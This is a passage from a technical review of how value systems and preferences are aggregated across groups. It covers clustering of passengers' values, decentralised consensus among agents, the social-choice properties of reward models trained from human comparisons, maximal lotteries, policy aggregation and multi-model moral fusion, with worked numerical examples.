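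Representativeness was 80.7% with one value system for everybody, 81.5% with two groups and 84.5% with three. The table gives the average results for three groups over ten runs.

| Group | Passengers | Weights: time / cost / comfort | Choices reproduced | Most distinctive trip purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 0.02 / 0.05 / 0.92 | 86.5% | Fewer business trips (6%, against 9% overall) |
| 2 | 88 | 0.70 / 0.04 / 0.26 | 79.7% | More business trips (23%) |
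| 3 | 38 | 0.05 / 0.89 / 0.06 | 81.6% | More shopping trips (16%, against 8% overall) |

The groups are well separated. Their conciseness is 0.429, which means that even the two most similar value systems disagree on about 43% of the comparisons.

Going from one group to three improves the fit by only 3.8 percentage points, or about a third of a choice out of each passenger's nine. Some gain would appear even without real groups, because the algorithm measures fit on the same choices it uses to assign people to groups. If passengers chose by coin toss, a single rule would match half of their choices on average, but the best of three unrelated rules for each passenger would match about 64%.

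The trip purposes are better evidence, because the algorithm never saw them. About 20 of the 88 passengers in the time-minded group were on business, compared with the 8 expected from the overall share. This makes sense, since people travelling for work care more about speed. The result for shoppers is weaker, since 16% of 38 passengers is only about 6 people.

Another result casts doubt on whether diversity made the single value system fit badly. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also trained one model for everybody without tying it to the three values. It reproduced 96.4% of the choices, far more than the three groups' value systems did. Part of that may be memorisation, because this figure too comes from the training choices. But if one model can fit nearly everyone, the passengers may agree more than the three groups suggest, and the main difficulty may be describing their choices as a weighted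 sum of these three values. The researchers acknowledge that the passengers' preferences are more complex than such a sum, and they accept the lower accuracy in exchange for an explanation in terms of values.

The names of the groups are also uncertain. In 28% of comparisons, one route had fewer changes and the other a shorter headway, and the researchers let the algorithm decide which was more comfortable. The single value system put 99% of its weight on comfort, which the researchers say may be because the algorithm was free to decide these cases. "Comfort" may therefore include other reasons for choosing a route. When the researchers stopped raising the penalty in step 4, three groups reproduced 86.4% of the choices, but their sizes changed to 166, 149 and 73. None of them gave time a weight above 0.12, so the business travellers' group, the most convincing of the three, lost the priority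 on time that had defined it.

### From single choices to behaviour

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to sequences of decisions, such as a firefighter's moves through a burning building. Agents compare two whole sequences. The shared interpretation now gives every step a reward for each value, and a sequence's score for a value is the sum of its rewards for that value. Each group gets a policy as well as a value system. The policy is a rule for choosing the next step, and a program learns it by trial and error.

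The program runs its current policies, asks randomly chosen agents to compare the resulting sequences, and then updates the groups, the rewards and the policies. New comparisons are important because rewards that fit the old ones may be wrong for behaviour the old ones did not include.

The tests used simulated agents. Fifteen firefighters had five sets of weights among them for professionalism and proximity, which here means saving lives at all costs. Twenty-eight agents in a driving simulation had fourteen sets of weights among them for reaching the destination, safety and comfort. The agents in each simulation were designed to interpret the values the same way, so the tests could not show what happens if agents disagree about what the values mean.

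The researchers compared the new method with the 2025 method and with PbMORL, an existing algorithm that learns policies for many possible weights. PbMORL does not form groups, so they assigned each agent to the best of a set of evenly spaced weights. The table shows averages over ten runs on comparisons kept out of the initial training data.

| Simulation | Method | Groups found | Representativeness | Conciseness |
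|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 2025 method | 2 | 0.915 | 0.163 |
| Firefighters | PbMORL | 2 to 4 | 0.922 | 0.067 |
| Firefighters | New method | 4 or 5 | 0.968 | 0.049 |
| Driving | 2025 method | 1 to 5 | 0.771 | 0.051 |
| Driving | PbMORL | 5 to 9 | 0.890 | 0.031 |
| Driving | New method | 4 to 6 | 0.908 | 0.044 |

The new method represented the agents best in both simulations. Its policies for the firefighters were also good, with the largest loss of utility relative to the best possible policies averaging 0.17. The average was 1.24 for PbMORL and 46.7 for the 2025 method, whose policies were useless. The paper does not test a model with a single group, so it gives no direct evidence of how much splitting a society improves the fit.

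The groups differ very little. For the firefighters, the two most similar groups disagreed on only about 5% of comparisons, and sometimes two groups with different weights ended up with the same policy. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026), which studies individual agents, notes the related difficulty that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A policy that imitates a group well is therefore weak evidence that the learned values are the group's own.

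The new method also has a different objective. It minimises

(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness)

because conciseness is often close to 0 and the researchers wanted to give more importance to representativeness. This can change the number of groups. Suppose two groups give a representativeness of 0.80 and a conciseness of 0.50, while five groups give 0.88 and 0.20. The 2025 formula prefers two groups, by 2.50 to 1.67. The 2026 formula prefers five, by 0.100 to 0.133 (lower is better). On the average results for the firefighters, the 2025 formula would even rank the 2025 method first, with 1.92 against 1.53 for the new one. Since the 2025 method's policies were useless, the change seems sensible, but it shows how much depends on the formula.

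Real people could not answer as many questions as the simulated ones did. If the settings in the full version of the paper are taken literally, 11 firefighters each compared 300 pairs of sequences every 500 steps for 200,000 steps, or about 1.3 million comparisons in total. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that real applications will need fewer questions.

### Agreements without a central authority

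Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues let agents differ in both their interpretations and their priorities. Each agent has two confidence bounds, one limiting how far it will move from its own decision matrix and the other how far it will move from its own weights. The problem is to divide the agents into groups and find a matrix and a set of weights for each group that maximise its members' total utility while staying within every member's bounds.

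An agent's utility from a proposed matrix is

u = −Σ [(x − xᵢ) / (1 − wᵢ)]²

where x is a mark in the proposed matrix, xᵢ is the agent's own mark and wᵢ is the agent's weight for the value concerned. The sum runs over all the marks. The utility from proposed weights has the same form, with weights in place of marks. Dividing by 1 − wᵢ makes agents resist changes most strongly on the values they care about most.

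No central computer collects everyone's value systems. Instead, the agents exchange messages:

1. Each agent starts from its own matrix and weights. Two agents form a link if both their matrices and their weights are close enough for the stricter of the two.
2. Each agent receives its neighbours' current matrices and weights and moves a small step towards them.
3. At the same time, it moves a little back towards its original views, in the direction that raises its own utility. This pull weakens over time, so that linked agents can eventually agree.
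4. If a mark has left the permitted scale, or the weights no longer add up to 1, the agent replaces its position with the nearest permitted one.
5. The agents check their links again, dropping neighbours who are now too far away and adding new ones who have come close enough.
6. They repeat steps 2 to 5 until their positions settle. Agents connected by links, directly or through others, form a group with one value system.

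For example, two of the four friends give a private car 3 and 1 for safety, and their weights for safety are 0.6 and 0.4. If they are linked and each moves a quarter of the way towards the other, their marks become 2.5 and 1.5 after the first round. Both marks eventually settle at about 2.38 instead of the average of 2, because the first friend cares more about safety.

This rule gives single-minded agents a great deal of influence. An agent's influence on a mark is proportional to 1 / (1 − wᵢ)², which is 4 for a weight of 0.5 and 100 for a weight of 0.9. Single-minded agents also have more influence when a group settles its priorities. Georgia, with a weight of 0.94 for religiosity in Lera-Leri and colleagues' data, would have about 35 times as much influence as a country that divided its weight evenly. An agent that wants more influence could therefore exaggerate a favourite value, as long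 as doing so did not break its links.

Even with the confidence bounds, agents can also end up further from their starting points than the definition of the problem allows. This is because step 5 compares agents' current positions with one another, not with their starting points. Suppose five agents give an option marks of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, have the same weights and accept a distance of less than 3. Each is close enough to the next, so all five are connected. If they move in small steps, they settle at 4. The agents who started at 0 and 8 have then moved by 4, further than they were willing to go, without losing a link.

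### Eight groups of residents, two groups of countries

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on the Dutch energy consultation, this time with 876 residents, and on 36 countries from the European Values Study. Nobody asked the residents or countries how far they would move, so the researchers gave every agent the same bounds, based on the first quartile, median, third quartile or maximum of the distances between all pairs of agents. They also let every agent contact every other one, so the tests do not show how the method works when agents can contact only a few others.

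The table shows how far apart the members of a group are on average.

| Data | Bounds | Groups | Distance between interpretations | Distance between priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch residents | Median | 8 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| Dutch residents | Third quartile | 3 | 1.86 | 0.12 |
| Dutch residents | Maximum | 1 | 2.47 | 0.25 |
| European countries | First quartile | 11 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| European countries | Median | 2 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
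| European countries | Third quartile | 1 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

With the tightest bounds, the Dutch residents formed 45 groups, one large and many with a single member.

Splitting Europe in two reduces the average distance between countries' interpretations by 38% and between their priorities by about half, which seems a real gain for one extra group. The Dutch figures are harder to assess. A resident's interpretation consists of zeros and ones, so two different interpretations are at least 1 apart. An average of 0.84 is possible only if many members have identical interpretations or if groups of one, which have no internal distance, lower the average. In the second case, the largest group could be nearly as divided as the whole population.

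Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues compare their method with the single consensus of Lera-Leri and colleagues mainly by plotting the agents' utilities. For the Dutch residents' priorities, the two tightest bounds gave a much narrower range of utilities than the single consensus and left fewer residents very unhappy. For the European countries, even two groups narrowed the range considerably.

These comparisons favour the new method because it maximises the utility being measured, while the older method minimises a different distance. The single group at the loosest bounds is a fairer comparison because it uses the same utility without splitting anyone. For the Dutch interpretations, the range of utilities was similar at all four bounds, including those that put everybody in one group. Smaller groups put more residents near the top of the range. But the narrower range, compared with the single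 consensus at p = 1, must come from the different objective, not the split.

The European marks show more directly what one consensus leaves out. The last row of the table below gives Lera-Leri and colleagues' consensus with equal weights and p = 2.

| | Same-sex parenthood, judged by religiosity / permissiveness | Divorce, judged by religiosity / permissiveness |
|---|---|---|
| One group | −0.62 / −0.38 | −0.37 / 0.15 |
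| Other group | 0.11 / 0.32 | 0.23 / 0.54 |
| Single consensus | −0.224 / −0.032 | 0.031 / 0.315 |

Same-sex parenthood, judged by permissiveness, is clearly bad in one group and clearly good in the other, but almost neutral in the single consensus. The same is true of divorce judged by religiosity.

One group, mostly Eastern European countries plus Italy and Portugal, prioritises religiosity. The other is mostly Western European and prioritises permissiveness. The paper attributes the higher marks to the religious group, but its labels are probably swapped, since the earlier data put Iceland far above Azerbaijan on same-sex parenthood.

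### A shared decision still has to be taken

A navigation app can recommend different trains to different passengers, so it can use several value systems without reconciling them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' separate policies suit such cases. But a municipality cannot both take the lead in energy policy and leave everything to the market, so it needs a single policy.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues used TOPSIS to rank the six energy options for each of the eight Dutch groups. Every option came first, or tied for first, in at least one group. They suggest that the municipality could adopt different policies in areas where one group has a large majority, or design campaigns for particular groups. Different policies for different areas would work only if like-minded people live near one another, which the study does not examine. Campaigns might win support for a decision, but the municipality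 would still have to choose an option first.

A voting rule could combine the groups' rankings, but it requires a decision about how much each group counts. With one vote per group and half a point for ties, the Borda count puts "become a major energy supplier" first with 24.5 points, ahead of storage with 23 and municipal leadership with 20. Yet the residents gave the major-supplier option the fewest points and municipal leadership the most. Counting residents instead of groups would avoid this result, but it would bring back the conflict between majorities and minorities that splitting the residents into groups was supposed to ease.

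Chakraborty and colleagues keep several scoring functions but choose one policy for everybody, the one that makes the worst-off group's score as high as possible. This protects minorities whatever their size. If a railway used the same rule to choose a single timetable, the 38 cost-minded passengers could overrule the 262 who cared most about comfort. The result would also depend heavily on how the algorithm drew the groups, because a faction of ten people would have a veto if it counted as a group and almost no influence otherwise. *MPO* (2025), which proposes an alternative for language models, describes this approach as resource-intensive, because it needs several scoring functions, and prone to unstable training.

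### Small groups and the number of groups

An average can hide a small group that the method represents badly. If a value system reproduced only 50% of the choices of eight train passengers instead of 85%, representativeness for all 388 would fall by just 0.7 points. Creating a separate group for those eight would therefore improve representativeness very little, and it would reduce conciseness if their views resembled another group's. In the driving simulation, the fourteen sets of weights ended up in four to six groups. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider this acceptable because fewer groups make a society easier to describe and representativeness was still 0.908. That is reasonable for drivers with nearly identical priorities, but the score alone can't show whether the badly represented agents are scattered or all belong to one minority.

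The decentralised method can preserve unusual views, because an agent whose views are not close enough to anyone else's stays in its own group. But many of the 45 Dutch groups contained only one person, and a list of such groups does little to summarise a society. Loosening the bounds moves these people into larger groups, possibly through a chain of intermediaries whose views are much closer to the centre.

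Neither method determines the number of groups on its own. For the train passengers, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues set maximums from two to twelve groups and always got the maximum. They attribute this to step 2, which favours fit over separation. The index that was supposed to choose the number of groups was highest for two, but they sensibly overruled it and preferred three, because two hardly improved on a single value system.

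For the Dutch residents, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues recommend the median bounds as the best balance between utility and interpretability. A municipality that preferred the third quartile would see three groups instead of eight from the same answers. The method was designed for agents who state their own bounds. If the residents did so, they would make part of this choice instead of the researchers. The program would then also have to compare each agreement with each resident's original views, so that nobody moved further than they had agreed to.

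## Language models trained on many people's judgements

Developers of language models usually treat everyone as one group, which avoids having to choose a number of groups. They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and pool the choices. They use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. They call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

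The agents are the people who compare answers, and the actions are the answers. The reward model gives each answer a single score, so it is a society-level ranking of every possible answer to a prompt, including answers that nobody has compared. The formula used to fit the scores also determines how the judgements are combined, and nobody votes on it. It is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which also linked scores to choices for the train passengers: the further one answer's score is above another's, the more likely people are to choose it. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Halpern and colleagues point out that this treats people as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noise around a shared truth. If an answer wins one in ten comparisons against another, the formula can't distinguish between a tenth of people having different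 values and everyone sharing the same values but choosing by mistake one time in ten.

### The voting rule inside the formula

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three people rank blue above red and red above green, while two rank red above green and green above blue. Blue therefore wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two colours, and red wins all of its comparisons with green.

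At the best fit, the slope of the error with respect to each score is zero. For the Bradley-Terry model, the scores must therefore reproduce each answer's average win rate against the others, though they need not reproduce its win rate against any particular one. An answer with a higher score also has a higher predicted win rate against the whole list. The scores therefore rank the answers by their observed average win rates, as the Borda count does.

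| Colour | Borda points | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 | 70% | 1.55 |
| Blue | 6 | 60% | 1.24 |
| Green | 2 | 20% | 0 |

The fitted scores rank red first and predict that blue beats red 42% of the time, although blue won 60% of those comparisons. The error comes from describing three win rates with one scale.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the result for any "hidden context", their term for something that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who made them. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from the list, and a separate free score for every answer. (The equation behind it is much older. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929.)

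The later training can give nearly all the probability to an answer with only a narrow lead. In the ideal case, it multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(β × r), where r is the answer's score and β sets the strength of the training, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the three colours start out equally likely, β = 1 gives red 51%, blue 38% and green 11%. With β = 10, red gets about 95% and blue nearly all the rest.

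Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people can exploit the Borda count's vulnerability to tactical voting here too. If blue's three supporters pretended to like red least, blue would win with 6 points to green's 5 and red's 4.

### A small majority preference against a large minority need

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20%, who are poorer, gain 10. Average utility rises by 1.2. But mentioning the grant wins only 20% of comparisons, so it scores 1.39 lower than leaving it out. The gap would be the same if the poorer students gained 1,000 units.

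Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no fitting method can solve this in general, because any procedure that uses only comparisons will rank average utilities wrongly for some population. The ranking is correct if people's departures from the average follow the same, reasonably regular distribution for every answer, but the grant breaks this condition because it matters far more to some people than to others. They also warn that a system that follows average utility may cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences. Averaging brings back Sen's comparability problem as well.

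Their own remedy gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of one number, and a wide spread shows where hidden context matters. They tested it on data in which some people had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, an ordinary reward model trained on both sets preferred the harmful reply 25.1% of the time. Ranking answers by the bottom 1% of their score distributions reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

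These results concern 2023 language models given two conflicting instructions, not people with different values. The same caution could be harmful when people's values conflict. The worst reaction to the grant information is a loss of 1, so a rule based only on the worst reactions would leave the information out, however much the poorer students gained from it.

Later work has focused on collecting more information from each person. Halpern and colleagues' survey of June 2026 reports that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population indifferent between two answers from one split evenly into two opposing groups, because both produce a 50-50 vote. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the kinds of people in the population. The survey also covers methods that time people's responses, since hesitation gives some indication of how strong a preference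 is, and methods that keep several reward models, as with the groups of train passengers.

### The list of answers affects the winner

Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. Adding green makes red win, even though all five people prefer red to green. This is the same kind of rank reversal that occurs in TOPSIS, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues count it among their main objections to standard training.

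For a language model the list is especially arbitrary, because a program usually writes the answers that people compare and may produce the same answer in many wordings. Suppose the program adds three shades of blue that nobody can tell from the original, so people choose among the blues at random. The original blue now gets 13.5 points and red gets 13, so blue wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia and co-authors, who give an answer less weight if it is similar to others on the list. If the four blues shared the weight of one colour, red would lead again, as it did before the copies were added. But somebody has to decide how to measure similarity, and changing one word may matter little in a recipe but a great deal in medical advice.

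Even tidying the data can change the voting rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers first keep only the majority's choice for each pair and discard the other votes as noise. Fitting scores to these majority choices amounts to using the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority. With the same five people's opinions as before, blue now comes first because it beats both other colours.

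### When everyone prefers an answer and it still scores lower

The Borda count always respects a unanimous preference. But the Borda result assumes that each answer's score can be set independently, whereas a real reward model calculates scores from features of the text so that it can score answers it has never seen.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest such model, in which the score is a weighted sum of features. They assumed that each person's ranking also follows from some weighted sum, so the model could reproduce any one person's ranking exactly. They proved that fitting the weights can still rank an answer below one that everybody likes less, which violates weak Pareto. It can also contradict a ranking that a majority supports on every pair, even when the model could have produced it. The proof covers the Bradley-Terry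 formula and essentially every other convex measure of error in common use.

The table adapts their example, with three answers and a slightly reworded version of each, marked with a star. Two people judge each answer by the sum of its detail and warmth, and a third wants as little detail as possible.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Persons 1 and 2 | Person 3 | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
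| A | 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 1.416 |
| A* | 2.99 | 2 | 4.99 | −2.99 | 1.411 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.960 |
| B* | 1.99 | 2 | 3.99 | −1.99 | 0.955 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.480 |
| C* | 0.99 | 1.02 | 2.01 | −0.99 | 0.476 |

All three people prefer C* to C, but C* gets the lower score. In the best fit, the weight is about 0.46 on detail and 0.02 on warmth, so C* loses more for its missing detail than it gains for its warmth.

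Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain this as the effect of a limit on the size of the weights. When people disagree about a pair of answers, a large gap between the two scores raises the loss whichever answer is ahead, because it makes somebody's choice very improbable. Disagreement therefore keeps the weights small, and fitting the model puts the weight where answers differ most. The unanimous pair differs by only a hundredth of a point in detail, so ranking it wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

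That also limits the practical damage in this example, where the mistake is a difference of 0.004 between two nearly identical answers. Large groups of people are also rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the problem is more realistic when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as in Constitutional AI. An answer could then earn a higher reward than another despite being both less helpful and more toxic.

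Ge and colleagues found that fitting the weights to the majority's choice on each pair removes the conflict with a consistent majority but can still overrule a unanimous preference. They found the same problem with every rule that uses only the direction of each majority and must return a ranking the model can express, and with the Kemeny rule under the same restriction.

The rule they propose, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, works as follows:

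1. Keep only the rankings that a weighted sum of the features can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.
2. Give each answer its Copeland score, the number of answers it beats by majority.
3. Put in first place the answer with the highest Copeland score that can come first in one of the remaining rankings.
4. Fill the second place in the same way, given the first, and continue to the end.

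In the example, the rule returns A, A*, B, B*, C*, C, which is the first two people's ranking. The rule satisfies both conditions, and raising the winning answer in someone's ranking can never make that answer lose. Ge and colleagues stress that their work is theoretical and that they did not aim to outperform existing training.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that the problem can persist with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width with bounded weights. Their examples are worst cases, built to make a model of a given size fail, so they don't show how often a large reward model overrules a unanimous choice. Choosing the comparisons differently may help more. Under suitable assumptions, a reward model that is a weighted sum won't overrule a unanimous choice if the compared answers differ equally often in every direction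 and always by the same amount, although it can still overrule a majority. Real comparisons are unlikely to be so even, but developers control which pairs they show.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop the assumption that a weighted sum can reproduce each person's ranking. Suppose three answers have a single feature, with values of 0, 1 and 2. A weighted sum can rank them only in ascending or descending order of that value, so it can't put the middle one first even if everybody likes it best. Nasipuri and colleagues add a correction to each answer's score and calculate the smallest total correction that satisfies the conditions. New answers have no corrections, so a working system can use only the weights. The researchers therefore developed a second version that also penalises the weights for each violation. On real data with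 several people's judgements, its weights produced 16.12% fewer violations than an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit.

### Maximal lotteries

A reward model must rank the answers even when majority preferences form a cycle. The Borda scores may then tie, leaving small chance differences in training to determine which answer ranks first. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the single winner with a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats on average in majority comparisons. A lottery suits a chatbot, which can vary its reply each time it answers the same question, better than a town that must choose one bus route.

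In Conitzer and colleagues' profile of 23 voters, where three voting rules picked three different winners, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7. In a cycle of three, the lottery gives each answer a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 3/11, B 7/11 and C 1/11. A's expected margin against the lottery is 1 × 7/11 from B minus 7 × 1/11 from C, which is zero. The expected margins of B and C are also zero, so the developers would not improve on the lottery by switching to any single answer.

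If one answer beats every other by majority, the lottery gives it a probability of 1. In the five-person example, blue would win every time, with or without green on the list. Exact copies of an answer do not affect the result either, though near-copies can. But the two people who prefer red would never get it. A maximal lottery randomises only when the majorities conflict and does not choose answers in proportion to their support, so 51% of people can determine all of the answers.

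Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to produce answers that people prefer at least half the time to those of any rival model, rather than fitting scores to answers. In practice, it does this by comparing the model's answers with those of other versions of itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this method gives a maximal lottery for a fixed prompt, if training omits the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

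Halpern and colleagues report a further argument for Nash learning, based on the loss of information about strength of preference. Suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people pick the better answer more reliably when the gap in utility is large. Let η measure how closely their choices follow their utilities. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. For large η, Bradley-Terry training has a distortion of at least about η, and possibly as much as a multiple of η². Nash learning has a distortion of at most about η/2, and no method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee less. This guarantee covers only average utility, so it doesn't specifically protect the worst-off.

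### Voting on whole policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies voting rules to policies, which are complete rules for choosing an action in each situation. Each agent has its own rewards for each action in each situation. Adding up the rewards would let an agent gain influence by doubling its own, so the method uses only each agent's ranking of the policies.

Alamdari and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes it a point in a geometric shape. An agent's rating of a policy is the fraction of the shape's volume made up of policies the agent likes less. The rating uses volume because there are infinitely many policies, so an agent cannot count how many rank below a given one. The Borda rule chooses the policy with the highest total rating. An approval rule counts how many agents rate a policy above a threshold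 such as 80%. Max-quantile fairness makes the lowest rating as high as possible.

Suppose a system divides its time among three actions, and each of three agents wants to avoid a different one. Equal thirds is the fairest policy, and each agent prefers it to 4/9, or 44%, of all policies. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always achieves at least 1/e, about 37%, for every agent, however many agents there are. (Their own example for the limit uses agents who each want one action, but equal shares would then do better, at 5/9.)

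The rules were tested on a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. The table gives the Gini index (lower is more equal) and Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the agents' results (higher is better). Each figure is an average over ten simulated cases.

| Rule | Gini, 5 agents | Nash, 5 agents | Gini, 10 agents | Nash, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
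| Highest minimum reward | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| 80% approval | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

Max-quantile fairness gives the most equal results in both settings, and the Borda rule comes close. But the comparison puts the two reward-based rules at a disadvantage. Alamdari and colleagues multiplied each agent's penalties by a random factor, then measured every agent's results on a scale from 0 to 1, which removes the factor. Rules that ignore the factor were therefore bound to look better. If the factor represented a real difference in how much the agents could lose, ignoring it would be a flaw.

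Measuring volume also brings back the problem of copies. If the system in the three-agent example lists the first action twice, under two names, policies that frequently choose that action take up more of the volume. The agent that opposes the action then prefers equal thirds to 74% of policies, while the other two agents prefer equal thirds to only 30%. Max-quantile fairness therefore raises the first action's share from 33% to about 53%, although only the list has changed.

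The method is still far from practical for language models. Finding the policy that the largest number of agents rank first is computationally hard even to approximate, so Alamdari and colleagues use general optimisation software for the voting rules. Their inspector has six actions in each of 243 situations, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of word fragments at every step. The method also needs each agent's rewards, which people seldom state.

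### Five moral models and one answer

VAS-CFA combines several models' judgements at the moment of answering. Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026), in *Enhancing Value Alignment of LLMs with Multi-Agent System and Combinatorial Fusion*, tuned five copies of an open model with 12 billion parameters, each to one moral standpoint: authority, care, fairness, loyalty or sanctity. The system works in five steps:

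1. Each of the five models answers the prompt.
2. Another language model splits the answers into "moral units", each making a single moral claim.
3. A classifier scores every unit for each of the five standpoints.
4. The system fuses the scores, or the rankings based on them, for each of the 26 groups of two or more standpoints.
5. A language model turns the selected unit into a full answer.

The two kinds of fusion can produce different rankings. In the invented example below, care strongly favours unit 1, while authority and fairness slightly favour unit 2. Ranks are in brackets, and a lower average rank is better.

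| Unit | Care | Authority | Fairness | Average score | Average rank | Weighted score | Weighted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 (1) | 0.8 (2) | 0.8 (2) | 0.87 | 1.67 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.2 (2) | 1.0 (1) | 1.0 (1) | 0.73 | 1.33 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0 (3) | 0 (3) | 0 (3) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Score fusion selects unit 1 and rank fusion selects unit 2. Choosing between them raises the old question of whether strength of preference or number of supporters should matter more. Score fusion again assumes that the standpoints' scores are comparable.

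The weights in the last two columns depend on "cognitive diversity", which compares two standpoints' scores after sorting each set from highest to lowest, regardless of which units the scores belong to. The diversity of two standpoints is √(Σ(difference)² / (n − 1)), where each difference is between scores at the same position in the two sorted lists and n is the number of units. Care's list is 1, 0.2, 0 and authority's is 1, 0.8, 0, so their diversity is √(0.36/2) = 0.42. A standpoint's diversity strength is its average diversity from the others, which is 0.42 for care and 0.21 for each of the other two. Score fusion weights each standpoint by its strength, which favours unusual standpoints, so care counts twice as much as authority. Rank fusion weights each standpoint by 1 divided by its strength, so care counts half as much as authority.

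This measure also fails to detect moral disagreement. If care gives three units 1, 0.5 and 0 while authority gives them 0, 0.5 and 1, the two rank the units in opposite orders, but their diversity is 0 because their sorted lists are identical.

Wu and colleagues tested the system on the Moral Integrity Corpus, a large collection of prompts, replies and answers revised by people. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares with the revised answer in the same order, and BERTScore measures how similar the two answers are in meaning.

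| Method | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model (loyalty) | 0.1376 | 0.8663 |
| Merging the five answers directly | 0.1318 | 0.8654 |
| Best earlier fusion method (CVA-GS-DYN) | 0.1450 | 0.8754 |
| Average score | 0.1594 | 0.8831 |
| Weighted score | 0.1598 | 0.8832 |
| Average rank | 0.1691 | 0.8847 |
| Weighted rank | 0.1692 | 0.8849 |

The best version improves on the earlier method by 17% on ROUGE-L and 1% on BERTScore. Weighting by diversity adds almost nothing. Wu and colleagues say ranks work better than scores because the models are diverse.

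But the gains come partly from the test itself. After step 4, the system has 26 candidate units for each type of fusion and keeps the one closest to the human-revised answer, which the benchmarks also use as their standard. The single models' replies were not selected this way. With a real user there would be no revised answer, so the system would need another way to choose, and the paper does not test one. The units are also short, like the revised answers, whereas the single models write longer replies covering several themes, and ROUGE-L penalises the extra words.

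Neither benchmark measures agreement among people. The five standpoints are tuned models, and nobody asked people who care most about loyalty, or about fairness, whether they accepted the fused answers. An answer identical to the revised one would get a perfect score even if most people objected to it.

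## When one ranking can stand for a whole society

VAS-CFA returned one answer no matter how much its five moral models disagreed, and most of the other methods also return a ranking for any group. A ranking is therefore not evidence that the group shares a view. It is more informative to check whether the agents' judgements produce a consistent order, how close that order is to each agent's own, and whether it stays the same after small changes to the rule, the weights or the votes. A group that passes one of these tests may still fail the others.

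### When majorities cannot form a cycle

In 1948, Duncan Black described a common situation in which majority voting avoids cycles, which is when agents' preferences are single-peaked. This means the actions can be arranged on a line so that each agent likes them less the further they are on either side of its favourite. Preferences over spending levels are often single-peaked, but someone who thinks a job is worth doing properly or not at all would be an exception, because they would rank a medium budget last.

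With three actions, single-peakedness means that nobody puts the middle one last. López-García's stakeholders meet this condition if we line up the services as S1, S2, S3. A ranks them in that order, B ranks them S2, S1, S3, and C ranks them S3, S2, S1, so nobody puts S2 last. Majority voting therefore had to produce an order, and it produced S2, S1, S3. The line also has a rough meaning, because the services get slower and less accountable from S1 to S3.

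Black also showed that, if the number of agents is odd, the winning action is the favourite of the median agent on the line. The agents whose favourites are at that point or to its right form a majority, and they all prefer it to anything on its left. By the same reasoning, a majority prefers it to anything on its right.

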